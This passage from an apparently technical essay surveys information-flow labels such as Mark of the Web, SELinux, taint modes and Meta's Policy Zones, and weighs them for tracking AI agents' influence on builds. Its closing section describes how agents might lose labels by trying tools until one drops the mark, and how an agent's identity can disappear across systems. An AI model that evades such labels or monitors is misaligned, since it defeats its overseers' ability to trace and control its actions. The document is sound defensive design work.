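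Programs have often failed to copy the mark to extracted files. An advisory published by Openwall (2025) describes a flaw in 7-Zip, a popular archive program, that let attackers build an archive whose files lost the mark when extracted. In *Reminder*, Stevens (2025) explains that this happened when one ZIP file contained another. Version 24.09 fixed the flaw, but Stevens considers it more important that 7-Zip doesn't copy the mark unless the user changes a setting. In August 2026, Cyber Security News reported that testers had unpacked a program with version 24.09 and found no mark on it. The default setting may explain their result.

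Disk images had a similar gap. A disk image is a file that Windows can open as if it were a separate drive. For years, Windows did not pass the mark from a downloaded image to the files inside it, and attackers used images to deliver malware without the usual warning. Microsoft began passing the mark to these files in November 2022.

A tracker in the kernel would handle archives better. When 7-Zip opened a marked archive, its process would take on the mark, as would every file it wrote, no matter how deeply the archives were nested. Disk images would still need a special rule, because Windows can display their files without any program copying them. The tracker would also cause label creep. If someone packed a hundred of their own files into an archive with one downloaded file, all of them would carry the mark after unpacking.

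### SELinux

The US National Security Agency originally developed SELinux, which has been part of the Linux kernel since 2003. SELinux gives every process and file a label that includes a type, and a policy lists what each type of process may do with each type of file. For example, a web server can read its pages but not the system's password file. Android also uses SELinux, so it protects many people who don't know about it.

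A policy can contain thousands of types, but most users don't write any of it. The companies and projects that distribute Linux or Android supply it, and administrators adjust it if necessary. Krohn and colleagues contrast this with decentralized systems such as Flume, which let ordinary applications create labels and set rules for them.

SELinux can block a forbidden action or, in permissive mode, only log it, so an administrator can correct the policy before enforcing it. But SELinux's types describe what a program or file is for, not what has influenced it. A web server that reads an agent's file keeps the same type, so SELinux alone couldn't connect the server's later actions to the agent.

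### Taint modes in Perl and Ruby

The programming language Perl has a taint mode that tracks untrusted input within a program. It marks data from files, users and the network as tainted, and the mark follows that data through most calculations. If tainted data would reach a shell command or determine which file to change, Perl stops the program with an error.

A programmer can remove the mark by testing a value against a pattern and using the part that matches:

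```
if ($name =~ /^([a-z]+)$/) { $name = $1; }
```

Perl's taint mode treats a name as untainted if the program extracts it with a pattern that allows only lower-case letters. This is a form of checked endorsement, but Perl doesn't test whether the pattern is strict enough, so a pattern that matches any text also removes the taint. Like most taint tracking, taint mode ignores most implicit flows.

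Ruby had a similar system, in which code could call a method named `untaint` to remove the mark. Libraries written in C had to copy the mark to their results themselves, and it could be lost if they didn't. Ruby's developers disabled the system in 2019 and removed its methods in 2022. Perl still has its taint mode, but it is off by default for most programs.

Both languages used a single mark, and their own developers wrote its rules, so keeping labels simple doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Most programs ran without these checks, so library authors probably had little reason to support them.

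### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta's Policy Zones is a rare example of information flow control used at large scale in industry. It is meant to ensure that the company uses data only for permitted purposes. Meta (2024) explains it with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers give the data a label such as `BANANA_DATA`, and the system checks where the data goes as programs run.

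Meta (2025) describes how Meta uses Policy Zones for information about messages, such as when they were delivered. If a query reads a table labelled `MESSAGING_DATA` and writes to another table, the second table needs the label too. If the label is missing, the system may add it automatically or show the engineer an error with possible solutions. Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day.

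Engineers introduce a new rule in stages:

1. They identify the data that the rule covers, with help from automatic classifiers.
2. They use records of earlier data flows to find out where the data goes.
3. For each destination, they either add the label, block the flow, or record that the restricted data doesn't actually reach it.
4. They run the rule in logging mode while they resolve the remaining violations, and then start blocking.

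A single rule can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, and connecting Policy Zones to Meta's main systems took years. Meta also needed tools to simulate a label's effects, because a new label could otherwise stop important jobs without warning.

Several early designs didn't work well at Meta's scale. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three that the company had to redesign: passing policies automatically from one service to the next, using a single policy for all privacy requirements, and checking every data store at one central point. Meta also started with a language that could express complicated rules, but engineers found it hard to work out why the system had blocked them. The company replaced the language with simple named labels and moved most exceptions into a separate process called reclassification.

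Meta also uses reclassification to limit label creep. This can rely on routine expert review or on methods that remove private information. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) mentions another option, which is to label data at different levels of detail, such as a whole table or only one column.

Policy Zones has an advantage over trackers on a developer's computer because most processing in Meta's data warehouse uses SQL, a database query language. A query names the tables it reads and writes, so the system can check it before it runs. General-purpose code is harder to track, and Meta still keeps some of the data such code uses in separate storage. A command such as `make` is more like that code than like a query.

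Meta's engineers openly describe these difficulties, but they don't report how often Policy Zones misses a flow or blocks legitimate work. Their account is therefore good evidence that a large company can deploy labels, but weaker evidence of how accurately the labels work. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company has extended its wider privacy infrastructure to AI products such as its smart glasses.

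### Which labels survived

| System | Labels | Who writes the policy | What happens on a violation | Does the label follow data? | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Solaris | Levels and categories | Security administrators | Blocked without authorization | Yes | Discontinued, though some features remain in Solaris |
| Asbestos, HiStar, Flume | Practically unlimited | Application developers | Blocked, sometimes without an error | Yes | None outside research |
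| Windows integrity levels | Four | Microsoft | Access denied | Only in limited cases | Standard in Windows |
| Mark of the Web | A few zones | Microsoft and application developers | Usually a warning or restricted mode | Only if programs copy it | Standard in Windows |
| SELinux | Often thousands of types | Mostly system suppliers | Blocked or logged | No | Common on Linux and Android |
| Perl taint mode | One mark | Perl's developers | Program stops | Yes, within a program | Optional |
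| Ruby taint mode | One mark | Ruby's developers | Error | Yes, within a program | Removed |
| Policy Zones | Many, with separate rules | Privacy teams | Logged at first, then blocked | Yes | Within Meta |

Who has to write the policy seems to matter more to a system's survival than how many labels it has. SELinux survived with thousands of types, while Ruby's system had one mark and was abandoned. Windows and Android users get working rules without writing any, and Meta has specialists and tools for writing them. Asbestos, HiStar and Flume instead expected the developers of each application to design its labels.

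The way a system reports violations can also make it harder to use. In Asbestos, the kernel may discard a message but still confirm to the program that it was sent. The kernel hides the failure because an error could reveal whether another process had read a secret. Flume can also drop messages silently, but it reports many mistakes earlier, when a program sets up a connection.

Silent failures would work badly for agents. In tests of ActPlane, agents complied far more often when they received the reason for a refusal. A monitor that protects secrets may have to withhold part of the reason, but one that enforces a *model* label can usually explain that a model wrote the file, because that is not normally a secret.

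The most widely used labels barely follow data. Windows integrity levels and SELinux types mostly stay the same when a program reads a file, and the Mark of the Web often disappears when a program makes a new file from a marked one. This limits label creep, but it also means that the labels can't be used to determine whether an agent influenced a build. Policy Zones does follow data, but it runs inside a company that controls most of the software and can pay experts to review exceptions. No label system in general use on personal computers has yet tracked data broadly without requiring much effort from users.

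### What agents could change

Agents could do much of the extensive work that earlier systems required. A coding agent could now make most of the changes that the wiki needed to run under Flume, and agents have already written ActPlane rules at low cost. Models can also help with labels. According to ZenML's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure Using LLMs for Asset Classification at Scale*, Meta has moved from using AI to assist human reviewers to having it classify some data by itself. The system turns its stable decisions into fixed rules, which run faster and are easier to check.

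However, any code that can remove a label has to be trustworthy, whoever wrote it. A person can read the 110 lines of `wrap`, but probably not the changes an agent makes to hundreds of programs. Letting agents add restrictions, as ActPlane does, is safer than letting them decide which labels to remove.

Agents may also lose labels more often than people do. A developer rarely tries several archive formats to avoid a warning, but an agent might try every available tool after an error and happen to find one that drops the label. @Scale's *Meta’s Journey to Safely Unleash Agents at Scale* (2026) warns that an agent's identity can also disappear when another system acts on its behalf. Meta uses adversarial agents to search its own infrastructure for paths where this happens.

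Even with its experience of Policy Zones, Meta relies heavily on separate identities and sandboxes to control its agents. In *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, Mangtani, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an extra mark on the user's credential, which shows that an agent is acting for the user and stays with the request as it passes between systems. The mark resembles a *model* label on requests, but it wouldn't mark a build that the developer later starts with their own credential. Mangtani and colleagues say they are still working on attribution across systems and on handling summaries and other data that agents derive from sensitive sources.

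Meta's experience also suggests how to introduce restrictions without driving people away. Mangtani and colleagues warn that people will avoid a controlled route if a workaround is faster. Meta therefore measures how often its safeguards interrupt agents, including the share of sessions affected and actions blocked. When interruptions become too frequent, engineers narrow the rules or give agents a safer way to do the same job.

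A tracker of model influence could start the same way, by recording labels without blocking anything. After a few weeks, the owner would know how many builds carried the *model* label and which of them a proposed rule would have stopped, and could narrow the rule before enforcing it.
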